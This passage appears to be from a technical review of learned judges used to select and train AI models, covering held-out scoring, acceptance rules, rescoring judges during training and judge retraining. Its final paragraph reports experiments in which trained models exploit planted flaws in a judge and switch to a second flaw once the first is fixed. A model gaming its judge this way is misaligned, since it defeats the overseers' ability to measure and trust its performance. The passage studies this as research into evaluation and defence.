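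Hidden scoring isn't enough if the test conditions are familiar. In one set of driving experiments, a judge that made no mistakes on the training process's own test scenes would have kept 8 of 15 new models, but all 15 drove worse in a city they hadn't seen. Those 8 had improved on the familiar scenes, so a more accurate judge couldn't have caught the problem. Fresh questions could have, but each new set needs new labels. Users also have to run the old judge or model on the new set, because a change in score might only mean that the new questions are harder.

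Huang and colleagues kept a new model only if the confidence interval for its improvement, as measured by the sealed judge, was entirely above zero. In a test on pairs of driving models, this rule accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 declines. But it was slow to accept small gains, and in another experiment it left all 21 later candidates undecided, although some had improved slightly. The final model scored 0.674 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.649 when the training process's own judge decided which models to keep and 0.689 when exact scores on the familiar scenes were used instead.

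### Rescoring during training

A user who trains a model against a judge should keep measuring the judge on the model's latest answers during training, because waiting until the end can be too late. In Wang's experiments, it typically took 13 to 49 steps for a judge's false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, to rise 30% of the way from its original value to 100%. Checking the judge on 100 wrong answers measures this rate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to notice a rise from 16% to 47%. If a third of the model's answers are correct, finding 100 wrong ones takes about 150 labels per check.

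Retraining or recalibrating the judge on the new answers is a separate step that can help or harm. In one experiment with agents that operate a computer, *SeekJudge* (2026) found that refitting the judge's scores to attempts from the training environments raised the agent's success on new tasks from 36.5% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues retrained their robot-arm judge on its own labels after each round. In one run, a batch of examples with no failures left the judge unable to recognise the next model's failures for three rounds. New training data for a judge should therefore include bad answers that people have labelled.

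Fixing the first flaw a model exploits doesn't make the judge safe. In four of Lyu and colleagues' runs with two planted flaws, the model first exploited the one it produced more often. In three of those four, by step 300 it had switched to the other flaw, which the judge accepted more readily.
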